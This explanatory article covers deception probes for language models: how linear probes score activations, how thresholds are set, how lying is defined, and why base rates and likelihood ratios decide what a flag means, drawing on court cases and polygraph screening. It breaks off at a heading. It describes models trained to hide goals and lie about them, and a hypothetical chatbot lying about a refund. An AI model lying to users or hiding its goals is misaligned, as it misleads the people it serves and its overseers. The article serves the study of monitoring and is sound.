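# Base rates, false positives and likelihood ratios in probe-based findings of AI deception

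## Probes, error rates and odds

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score how much a statement looks like a lie. Researchers build probes to audit models before release, monitor them in use, and investigate incidents. Someone investigating an incident needs to know how likely it is that a statement the probe flagged was a lie. That probability depends on the probe's error rates and on how often the model lies.

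Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether a refund has gone out. The chatbot replies that the shop sent it on Monday, but the shop has sent nothing. The customer says the chatbot lied, while the shop says the reply was a mistake. A probe running on the chatbot flagged the reply, and an investigator must decide who is right.

The wording of a chatbot's reply can't show whether it is lying, because a mistaken chatbot could produce the same sentence. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built such a case with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden belief or behaviour. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. Only one of them had the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. Any difference between them had to be inside the models, where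 probes take their measurements.

### From activations to a flag

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These numbers, called activations, encode what the model has computed about the text so far. People cannot understand the raw lists by reading them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

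A probe makes something of them by looking for a direction. If each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, many concepts turn out to correspond to directions in that space, and the angle between an activation and the direction for "male", say, measures how much of that concept the text contains. This is the explanation that Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, gives before arguing that no probe can capture truth in full. A linear probe bets that honest and lying statements also differ along some direction. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

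score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training means choosing w and b so that scores are high on examples labelled as lying and low on examples labelled as honest. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression.

The labelled examples can be very simple. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took about 200 plain facts, such as "The blue whale is the...", and wrote each into the model's response twice, in the same words. One version followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They dropped the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the finished sentence was true. The probe could then tell the two versions apart only by the instruction's effect on the model's activations.

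The label in this recipe records which instruction the model received. Nobody checks whether the model lied, and the probe learns whatever separates the two instructions, so its performance depends heavily on their exact wording. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly.

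A trained probe of this type produces one score per token, and a reply may run to hundreds of tokens. Researchers usually average these scores to get a single score for the reply. Some probes instead use only the activations at the last token, or those at the model's answer to a follow-up question such as "did you lie?"

The final step is to set a threshold and flag every reply that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. A common choice is to run the probe on the model's answers to a collection of everyday requests and set the threshold so that 1% of those answers exceed it. The 1% is therefore chosen in advance, and it describes only the answers to those everyday requests.

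A small mistake in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change its measured performance. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025. The original code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. The published method was to average the token scores within each answer and set the threshold at the score that 1% of answers exceeded. The two thresholds differ, partly because long answers add more tokens to the pool than short ones. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the share of lies that the probe caught on a test set of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

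### What counts as a lie

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model makes while believing it false. Hollinsworth and colleagues use nearly the same definition but call such a statement a "knowing falsehood". Neither definition requires the model to intend to mislead anyone.

In everyday usage, lying usually requires an intent to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition is universally accepted, but the traditional one has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have rejected the last condition. The broader definition used in computer science, which leaves intent out, therefore has support in philosophy too.

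There are also practical reasons for leaving intent out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe something. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes intent in its definition of lying but does not test for it. It compares what a model says with what it believes, and relies on the design of its scenarios to supply the intent.

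Applied to the refund, the definition separates three cases that a customer might lump together:

- The chatbot misread the payment record and took the refund to have gone out. Its reply was false, but this is an honest error.
- The chatbot's internal state represented the refund as unsent, and it said "Monday" anyway. This is a lie, whatever the purpose.
- The chatbot knew that nothing had gone out and replied, "Refunds normally arrive within two days." If that is true of refunds in general, the reply is misleading without being a lie.

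The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human example of the last case. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A probe that perfectly detected statements the speaker believes to be false would miss Mary's deception. It would flag the prisoner in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, who tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believes this to be false, and turns out to be right.

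Whether a statement counts as deceptive then depends on what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain the fact, as when the chatbot has just received a message reading "refund failed". The model may give the opposite answer once the pressure to say something false is gone. Or its training may be such that it must have learned the fact. Ren and colleagues rely on the second kind. They ask the model the same question three times in neutral terms and, if the answers are inconsistent, record that it has no belief.

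This evidence is not conclusive. Smith and colleagues found that telling Google's Gemini model it was Qwen, a rival system, appeared to change what it believed about its own identity, so a reply that looks like a lie may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test probes only on lies that some other method has exposed, and those may be easier to detect.

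### The four outcomes

Once lying is defined and a threshold is set, every statement falls into one of four cells. The table below shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest statements, in which a probe catches 73.2% of the lies and flags 1% of the honest statements. Honest statements include false ones that the model believed.

| | Lie | Honest statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
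| Flag | 732 | 10 | 742 |
| No flag | 268 | 990 | 1,258 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of lies that the probe flags, which here is 732 out of 1,000, or 73.2%. Other names for it are recall and the true positive rate. The **false positive rate** is the share of honest statements that the probe flags, which here is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Each rate is calculated within one column, so it is conditional on whether the statement was a lie.

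The investigator, by contrast, knows that a statement was flagged and wants to know whether it is a lie. The relevant figure is the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged statements that are lies. In the top row, that is 732 out of 742, or 98.7%.

This figure depends on the **base rate**, which the probe does not affect. The base rate is the share of lies among the statements from which the disputed one comes. In the table it is 50%, because the imaginary tester chose equal numbers of lies and honest statements. Researchers often do the same; Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their 163,016 training transcripts exactly. A shop's chatbot presumably lies in fewer than half its replies, and the positive predictive value falls as lies become rarer.

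**AUROC** is a further measure, one that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting as half. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest statements score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

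A probe can have a reasonably good AUROC and still be nearly useless at flagging lies, because AUROC ignores the threshold. Cooney and colleagues report a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on a group of model organisms. Its balanced accuracy on the same models was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements left unflagged. The probe's scores carried some information about lying, but the threshold was in the wrong place to use it.

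### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Reasoning from a flag to a lie is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds = p / (1 − p)  and  p = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4, or 75%, and even odds are 50%. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The **prior odds** are the odds that the statement was a lie before anyone takes the probe's reading into account, and the **posterior odds** are the odds afterwards.

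The **likelihood ratio** connects them. It is the probability of the reading if the statement was a lie, divided by its probability under a stated alternative. For a flag in the table, with "the statement was honest" as the alternative, the ratio is 73.2% divided by 1%, or 73.2, so a lie is 73.2 times as likely to be flagged as an honest statement. The ratio measures how strongly the flag favours lying over honesty. It does not mean the odds are 73 to 1 that the chatbot lied.

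The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative to deception is being considered, so the alternative has to be stated. The shop says the chatbot made a mistake about the refund. A false positive rate measured on ordinary, mostly correct answers may not be the right denominator for testing that explanation, because the probe may flag honest mistakes at a different rate.

### What "99% accurate" can mean

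Suppose the company that sells the probe tells the investigator that it is 99% accurate. The table alone offers several readings of the claim.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results among all statements | 1,722 of 2,000 | 86.1% |
| Lies that the probe flags (sensitivity) | 732 of 1,000 | 73.2% |
| Honest statements that the probe leaves alone | 990 of 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Flagged statements that are lies (positive predictive value) | 732 of 742 | 98.7% |

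Two of these figures round to 99%, and a seller could quote either one for a probe that misses more than a quarter of all lies. A quoted 99% could also be an AUROC. In the experiment with the two denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.5%, and at the threshold they used, the same probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. That false positive rate is three times the one in the table, which matters a good deal when a chatbot is accused of lying on the basis of one flag.

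Even simple accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, can mislead. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

A single figure can also average over very different cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on one large model. The test set included both deceptive replies that the model was instructed to give and deceptive replies that it gave spontaneously. The detector separated the instructed ones from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. Nobody told the shop's chatbot to lie about refunds, so if it did lie, the lie was spontaneous, whereas the 0.98 mostly reflects how well the detector catches instructed lies.

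## From a flagged statement to the probability of a lie

Bayes' rule combines a probe's error rates with the prior odds of a lie to give the probability that a flagged statement was a lie. No test of the probe supplies those prior odds.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

P(flag | lie) is the probability that the probe flags a statement if it is a lie, and P(lie | flag) is the probability that a statement is a lie if the probe flags it. These two probabilities are usually different. A National Academies teaching module on statistical evidence gives the example of rolling a die. The chance that an odd roll is a 1 is one in three, but a roll of 1 is certain to be odd.

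There are two ways to work out how often a statement is both a lie and flagged. One is to take all the lies and find the share that the probe flags. The other is to take all the flags and find the share that are lies. Both must give the same answer, and the same goes for honest statements:

P(lie) × P(flag | lie) = P(flag) × P(lie | flag)

P(honest) × P(flag | honest) = P(flag) × P(honest | flag)

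Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(flag) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(lie | flag) / P(honest | flag) = [P(lie) / P(honest)] × [P(flag | lie) / P(flag | honest)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

The National Academies module applies the rule to a blood test for prostate cancer. The test comes back positive for about 70% of men who have the cancer and 10% of men who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 7. If one in eleven similar patients has the cancer, the prior odds are 1 to 10. A positive result raises them to 7 to 10, so the patient's probability of having the cancer is 41%, not the 70% rate at which the test detects it.

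The rule also applies when the probe doesn't flag a statement. The probe in the running example leaves 26.8% of lies and 99% of honest statements unflagged, a ratio of 0.27, so the absence of a flag cuts the odds of a lie to about a quarter of their earlier value. For an investigator who started at even odds, the chance that the chatbot lied is still 21%.

### One hundred lies in 100,000 statements

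In the running example, a flag's likelihood ratio is 73.2. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the chatbot's statements is a lie. This base rate is only an illustration, since finding a realistic one is a separate problem.

Among 100,000 statements there are then 100 lies and 99,900 honest statements. The probe flags about 73 of the lies and 999 (1%) of the honest statements, so about 6.8% of the 1,072 flagged statements are lies. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 73.2 gives odds of about 1 to 13.6. Someone who checked every flagged statement would read about 15 for each lie they found.

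The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, again with 100,000 statements each time.

| Base rate | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Posterior odds of a lie | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 1 to 137 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 1 to 13.6 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 732 | 990 | 1 to 1.35 | 42.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 7,320 | 900 | 8.1 to 1 | 89% |
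| 1 in 2 | 36,600 | 500 | 73.2 to 1 | 98.7% |

Every row uses the same probe. From the top row to the bottom, the number of false flags only halves, while the number of correct flags grows 5,000-fold. In a balanced test, 98.7% of the probe's flags are correct. A customer who relies on that figure when running the probe on a chatbot that lies once in 1,000 statements will find that more than nine flags in ten are wrong.

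A benchmark can guard against this by fixing the base rate before reporting results. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that monitor language models for unethical behaviour, uses a measure called Precision@π. This is the share of flags that would be correct at a base rate, π, chosen to match real use, whatever the mix of cases in the test set.

Anyone who searches a long enough record of an honest chatbot's replies will almost certainly find one that the probe flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the probability of at least one false alert among n independent innocent cases as 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a batch of 100 honest replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one flag, and a batch of 300 has a 95% chance.

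### The break-even base rate

A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when the posterior odds are even. For that, the prior odds must be exactly 1 divided by the likelihood ratio:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = 1 / 73.2

base rate = 1 / (1 + 73.2) = 1.35%

This is about one lie in 74 statements. If the model lies less often than that, a flagged statement is more likely honest than not.

The same equation can start from the base rate and give the likelihood ratio that a probe would need. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general form. For a share α of flags to be correct at base rate π, the ratio must be at least

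[α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

If one statement in 100 is a lie, a probe needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct, and 891 for 90% of them to be correct. If only one statement in 1,000 is a lie, it needs a ratio of 999 for half of its flags to be correct.

Pollanen examines the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Between 2% and 5% of defendants are re-arrested for a violent offence in that period, and the published evidence puts the scores' likelihood ratios at roughly 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, even a ratio of 6 makes a "high risk" label correct only about 16% of the time. A ratio of 73.2, like that of the probe in the running example, would raise this to 69%. The probe is therefore strong by the standards of tools already used on people, but its flags are still open to doubt because lies may be much rarer than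 3%.

Being right half the time is also a low standard for an accusation. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, and they give 95% as an example of the confidence a safety argument might need. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 73.2 reaches 95% only if about one statement in five is a lie to begin with. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall well short of the strong hope, but they think a weaker one is still plausible, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and a moderate signal is enough.

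### Why false positives matter more than missed lies

A developer who wants flags to be more trustworthy could try to catch more lies or to flag fewer honest statements. The table below compares these two approaches when one statement in 1,000 is a lie.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 73.2 | 6.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9.1% |
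| 73.2% | 0.5% | 146 | 12.8% |
| 73.2% | 0.1% | 732 | 42.3% |
| 36.6% | 0.1% | 366 | 26.8% |

A probe that caught every lie would still be wrong in ten flags out of eleven. Halving the false positive rate raises the share of correct flags more than perfect sensitivity does, and cutting it to a tenth raises that share far more. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, the probe's flags are much more likely to be correct even if it catches half as many lies as before.

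Doubling the sensitivity would raise the likelihood ratio exactly as much as halving the false positive rate. But sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 73.2% can increase the ratio by a factor of 1.37 at most, while the false positive rate can in principle fall a hundredfold or more. When lies are rare, nearly all the flags come from honest statements, and only a lower false positive rate reduces their number.

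Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone built deception probes. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits what a system for detecting break-ins can achieve, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

A more recent example comes from detectors of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble that combines several. If one image in 100 is synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high, but the published figures imply that it catches only about 6% more of the synthetic images.

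Combining detectors can raise or lower the false positive rate, depending on how they are combined. If an auditor runs ten probes, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and counts a flag from any of them, the overall rate is almost 10% when their errors are independent. Requiring two probes to agree lowers the rate. If each flag has a likelihood ratio of 73.2, two independent flags have a joint ratio of about 5,360, enough to make a lie 84% likely at a base rate of one in 1,000. But two probes that read the same activations and learned from similar examples are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to flag the same honest statements, the second flag adds little evidence.

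Pollanen proves that rescaling a probe's scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. Rescaling can make the probe's stated probabilities more accurate, but a better ratio requires a different threshold or a better probe. A stricter threshold usually produces fewer false positives but misses more lies. That may suit an investigator who is about to accuse a chatbot of lying, but may not suit a monitor meant to catch as many lies as possible.

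### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of them had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney about a case in which the defendant and the perpetrator shared a blood type found in 10% of the population. The attorney reasoned that an innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching, so this defendant had a 10% chance of being innocent and a 90% chance of being guilty.

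The attorney mistook the share of innocent people who match, which is 10%, for the share of matching people who are innocent. To work out the second share from the first, he would have needed to know how likely the defendant was to be guilty on the rest of the evidence.

Thompson and Schumann illustrate the error with briefcases. If every lawyer owns one and so does one person in ten overall, the attorney's reasoning implies that any man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. Most briefcase owners are not lawyers, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers. In the blood-type case, if the other evidence made guilt 20% likely, the prior odds would be 1 to 4. The match multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 4, or a 71% probability of guilt.

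Wording alone can lead people into the fallacy. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a description of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's mask. Half read that an innocent suspect would have only a 2% chance of matching. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the figure that the fallacy produces, compared with 3 of 72 in the second.

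In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the case of Troy Brown, whom a Nevada jury had convicted of sexually assaulting a child. The state's expert testified that Brown's DNA matched a sample from the crime and that one person in 3,000,000 would match by chance. Under questioning, she agreed that it was "not inaccurate" to call this figure the likelihood that the sample came from someone else. The prosecutor told the jury in closing that they could be "99.999967 percent sure".

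The Supreme Court called the exchange a classic example of the error, and the state conceded that its expert had overstated the evidence. The Court still ruled against Brown, holding that the DNA match remained powerful evidence of guilt. The arithmetic in the National Academies module supports that conclusion. With even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of 3,000,000 gives posterior odds of 3,000,000 to 1, almost exactly what the prosecutor claimed. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are still 3,000 to 1.

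In *McDaniel v. Brown*, the faulty reasoning came close to the right answer because the evidence was strong enough to overwhelm almost any prior odds. A probe's flag is weaker evidence: with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 73.2, the posterior odds of a lie are about 1 to 14, or a 7% chance. Someone who applies the same faulty reasoning to the flag can mistake that 7% chance for a 99% one.

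The ratio of 3,000,000 also applied only if the alternative source was an unrelated stranger. Brown had four brothers, and a biologist who reviewed the testimony put the chance that a given brother would match at 1 in 263. If the alternative source is that brother, the ratio is 263. Similarly, the probe's 1% may not apply if the alternative to a lie is an honest mistake, as the shop claims.

The probe flags 1% of honest statements, so it would be correct to write in a report on the refund reply, "If the reply was honest, there was a 1% chance that the probe would flag it." It would be a fallacy to write, "The probe flags only 1% of honest statements, so it is 99% certain that the model lied." At a base rate of one lie in 1,000 statements, the probability that the model lied is 6.8%. It would be 99% only if the base rate were about 57%.

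A subtler version of the error mistakes the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds: "The model is 73 times more likely to have lied than not." The likelihood ratio takes account of both error rates, but it equals the posterior odds only when the prior odds are 1, as Cuellar (2025) points out in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*. The speaker has therefore implicitly assumed that the model lies half the time. The correct statement is "A flag is 73 times as likely if the model lied as if it was honest."

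Cuellar gives an example adapted from a real murder case. Police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's garden that was consistent with the victim's jacket. There were about 5 million such tabs in the state, and Cuellar guesses that there were 100 times as many of other kinds. A match is then 101 times as likely if the tab came from the jacket as if it did not. But if each of the 505 million tabs is equally likely to be the victim's, the prior odds that this one was are 1 to 505 million, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million. That prior is surely too low, since it ignores whatever else connected the two men. Still, the example shows that the likelihood ratio can be 101 even when the tab almost certainly did not come from the jacket.

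An expert who makes this mistake in court gets a number wrong and, according to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Probabilities for propositions*, also encroaches on the role of the judge or jury by stating how probable one side's account is. Under European reporting rules, forensic experts should therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the posterior odds to the court.

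Even a correct posterior probability does not establish blame. In *McDaniel v. Brown*, the Supreme Court warned against the further error of treating the probability that a defendant left the DNA as the probability of guilt. A defendant may have left DNA at the scene for an innocent reason. Likewise, a probable lie may not have been meant to mislead the customer.

### The defence attorney's fallacy

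At a base rate of one in 1,000, the probe flags 999 honest statements for every 73 lies. It would still be a fallacy for the shop to argue that the flag is worthless and the investigator should ignore it. Thompson and Schumann, who first heard this kind of argument from a defence attorney, call it the defence attorney's fallacy. In the original version, a suspect shares a blood type with 1% of the population. The attorney points out that a city of a million has 10,000 such people and concludes that the match means almost nothing.

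The numbers are right in both cases, but a flag can be evidence of a lie even when most flags are false. Before the probe's reading, the refund reply had a 0.1% chance of being a lie, and the flag raised that to 6.8%. The reply is still probably honest, but it is 68 times as likely to be a lie as before. A flag would be no evidence only if the probe flagged lies and honest statements at the same rate, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.

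People seem to find this argument more convincing than the prosecutor's. In a second experiment, Thompson and Schumann described a murder to 73 students. A detective thinks a neighbour has a 10% chance of being the killer, then learns that the neighbour has the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. The students read a fallacious argument for each side, and 68.5% called the defence's reasoning correct, compared with 28.8% for the prosecution's. By Bayes' rule, the detective should now be 92% sure. The students' average answer was 28%, and in more than half of their responses they said that the detective should not change his estimate.

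In the first experiment, too, students on average gave the matching hair less weight than Bayes' rule would. Their final estimates averaged 63%, while applying the rule to each student's own starting estimate gave an average of 93%. A reader of a probe report may therefore undervalue a flag as easily as overvalue it, and a warning only about the prosecutor's fallacy could lead some readers to undervalue flags even more.

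The defence argument also leaves out the other evidence. Most of the 10,000 people with the rare blood type were never suspects, and most of the 999 honest statements that the probe flags are about things like opening hours and parcel sizes, which nobody disputes. Suppose the shop's records show that the chatbot received a "refund failed" message just before it told the customer that the money had gone out. The investigator might judge from this alone that there was a 20% chance of a lie, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. If the likelihood ratio of 73.2 holds for replies of this kind, the flag raises the odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

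## What polygraph screening showed about rare deception

The US government faced the problem of detecting rare lies decades before anyone built a deception probe. Federal agencies gave polygraph tests, which record breathing, blood pressure and skin conductivity during questioning, to criminal suspects and to thousands of employees who were not suspected of anything. The fullest analysis of how these two uses differ is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Energy requested the study because it was worried about security at its laboratories. The study committee concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, called the test a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' news release about the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

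### The false positive index

The committee expressed the trade-off as a single number, the **false positive index**, which is the number of false positives for each deceptive person the test catches:

false positive index = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [false positive rate / sensitivity]

This index is the inverse of the posterior odds from Bayes' rule, so an index of 4 means the odds that a person who failed was lying are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

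To compare tests of different quality, the committee used an accuracy index, A, which is the same as the AUROC. It assumed that the scores of truthful and deceptive people form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, A determines how far apart the curves are, and the choice of threshold then determines both error rates. At an A of 0.80, a threshold that flags 50% of liars also flags 12% of truthful people. The committee warned readers not to take the resulting numbers literally, but expected their orders of magnitude to be correct.

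The table below gives some index values from *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the study published by the National Academies Press.

| Base rate | A = 0.90, catches 80% | A = 0.90, catches 20% | A = 0.60, catches 80% | A = 0.60, catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 20 | 741 | 370 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 2.0 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
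| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The worst index value in each row is about 37 times the best, due to differences in accuracy, threshold or both. Down each column, where only the base rate changes, the index falls about 1,000-fold. The committee therefore called the base rate by far the most important of the three factors.

The base rate and the likelihood ratio count equally in the formula, but the base rate matters more here because it varies more. It ranges from about one in two among suspects to one in 1,000 or less among employees, while the likelihood ratios in the table range only from about 1.4 to 50. A much better test could make up for a low base rate, as a DNA match can. Under the committee's bell-curve model, a probe with a sensitivity of 73.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would have an A of about 0.98. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its false positive index is 13.6,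 far lower than the polygraph's.

### Suspects and spies

The committee illustrated the effect with two imaginary groups of 10,000 people each. One consists of criminal suspects, of whom 5,000 are guilty, and the other of government employees, of whom 10 are spies. Both groups take the same test with an A of 0.90, which the committee considered better than the polygraph is in practice. The figures below come from the National Research Council, except those for suspects at the second threshold, which follow from the appendix.

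| Threshold | Suspects who fail | Guilty among them | Employees who fail | Spies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of liars | 4,800 | 4,000 (83%) | 1,606 | 8 (0.5%) |
| Catches 20% of liars | about 1,020 | 1,000 (98%) | 41 | 2 (5%) |

Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who fail a polygraph are guilty, but only 0.5% to 5% of the employees who fail are spies.

A weaker test, with an A of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 50%, shows a similar contrast. If other evidence had already made guilt as likely as innocence, someone who fails is 81% likely to be lying. If the same test screens a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is deceptive, someone who fails is 0.4% likely to be lying. The likelihood ratio is about 4.3 in both cases.

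Nobody knows the true base rate of spying, but the National Research Council set rough limits on it. The FBI had employed perhaps 100,000 agents in its history and had caught one major spy among them. Even if the security agencies had ten times as many serious threats as the press reported, the base rate would be very low. The rate would be far higher for lesser offences, such as telling a spouse something classified, so an agency has to decide which offences it is looking for before it can state a base rate.

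### Screening and specific incidents

The committee rejected screening partly because deception is rare and partly because the polygraph is probably less accurate when the examiner has no particular event to ask about. After a theft, an examiner can ask, "Did you take the file home yesterday?" In screening, the examiner has to ask something like, "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest employee may not be sure of the answer, and the National Research Council notes that some examinees may believe they are lying when they are telling the truth.

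The vague questions also undermine the usual scoring method. In a comparison question test, the most common type of polygraph test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the offence with their reactions to questions about common misdeeds, such as lying to get out of trouble. In theory, guilty people react more to the first kind of question and innocent people to the second. The two kinds are harder to tell apart when the main questions are also about general past conduct.

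Hardly any research measured how much accuracy suffers as a result. All 57 studies the committee used to quantify accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and in almost all of the studies at least 20% of the people tested were guilty. The committee refused to apply the studies' results to screening.

A separate commission on FBI security, led by former FBI director William Webster, proposed testing only the staff who could do the most damage, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council replied that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives, but not the chance that a given innocent person fails or that a given failure is false. The claim about a given failure holds only if spies are no more common in the smaller group. If they are more common there, Bayes' rule implies that each failure is less likely to be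 false.

### Thresholds and deterrence

An agency that cannot make its test more accurate can still trade false positives against missed spies by changing the threshold for failing. The committee called a threshold "suspicious" if little evidence is enough to fail someone and "friendly" if it takes a lot. In the example with 10 spies, eight of them fail under the suspicious threshold, along with 1,598 loyal employees, and the agency must investigate everyone who fails. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers were effectively sidelined, some for years. Under the friendly threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the 10 spies pass.

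Several agencies seemed to have chosen thresholds that few people would fail. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 people tested, or about 3%, had shown significant responses or volunteered substantive information. If the polygraph's A is 0.80, a test that fails 3% of people catches only about a quarter of serious violators. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested 700 staff, and less than 1% had results that remained unresolved. At the same A, a test that fails 1% of people would catch 13% of violators.

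Passing such a test is very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. With the friendly threshold in the example, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the committee found that many officials believed anyone who passed was "cleared", and it worried that agencies would relax their other precautions.

Defenders of screening can argue that it deters spies. A potential spy who expects the polygraph to work may not apply for the job or may confess during the test. The National Research Council thought this likely but found little scientific evidence about what makes deterrence succeed or fail. Deterrence depends on people believing in the test, so even an inaccurate test could deter them. It can therefore justify a screening programme without making a failed test stronger evidence against an employee. The committee advised agencies that did screen to treat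 a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but no such second test exists for lying.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, describe court testimony that the FBI put great weight on not missing guilty suspects and counted inconclusive results as deceptive. Honts had earlier estimated that 83% of innocent people tested under this policy would face interrogation. Even if every guilty suspect failed the test, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2 (100% divided by 83%), so failing would be almost no evidence of guilt.

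### When a confession counts as the truth

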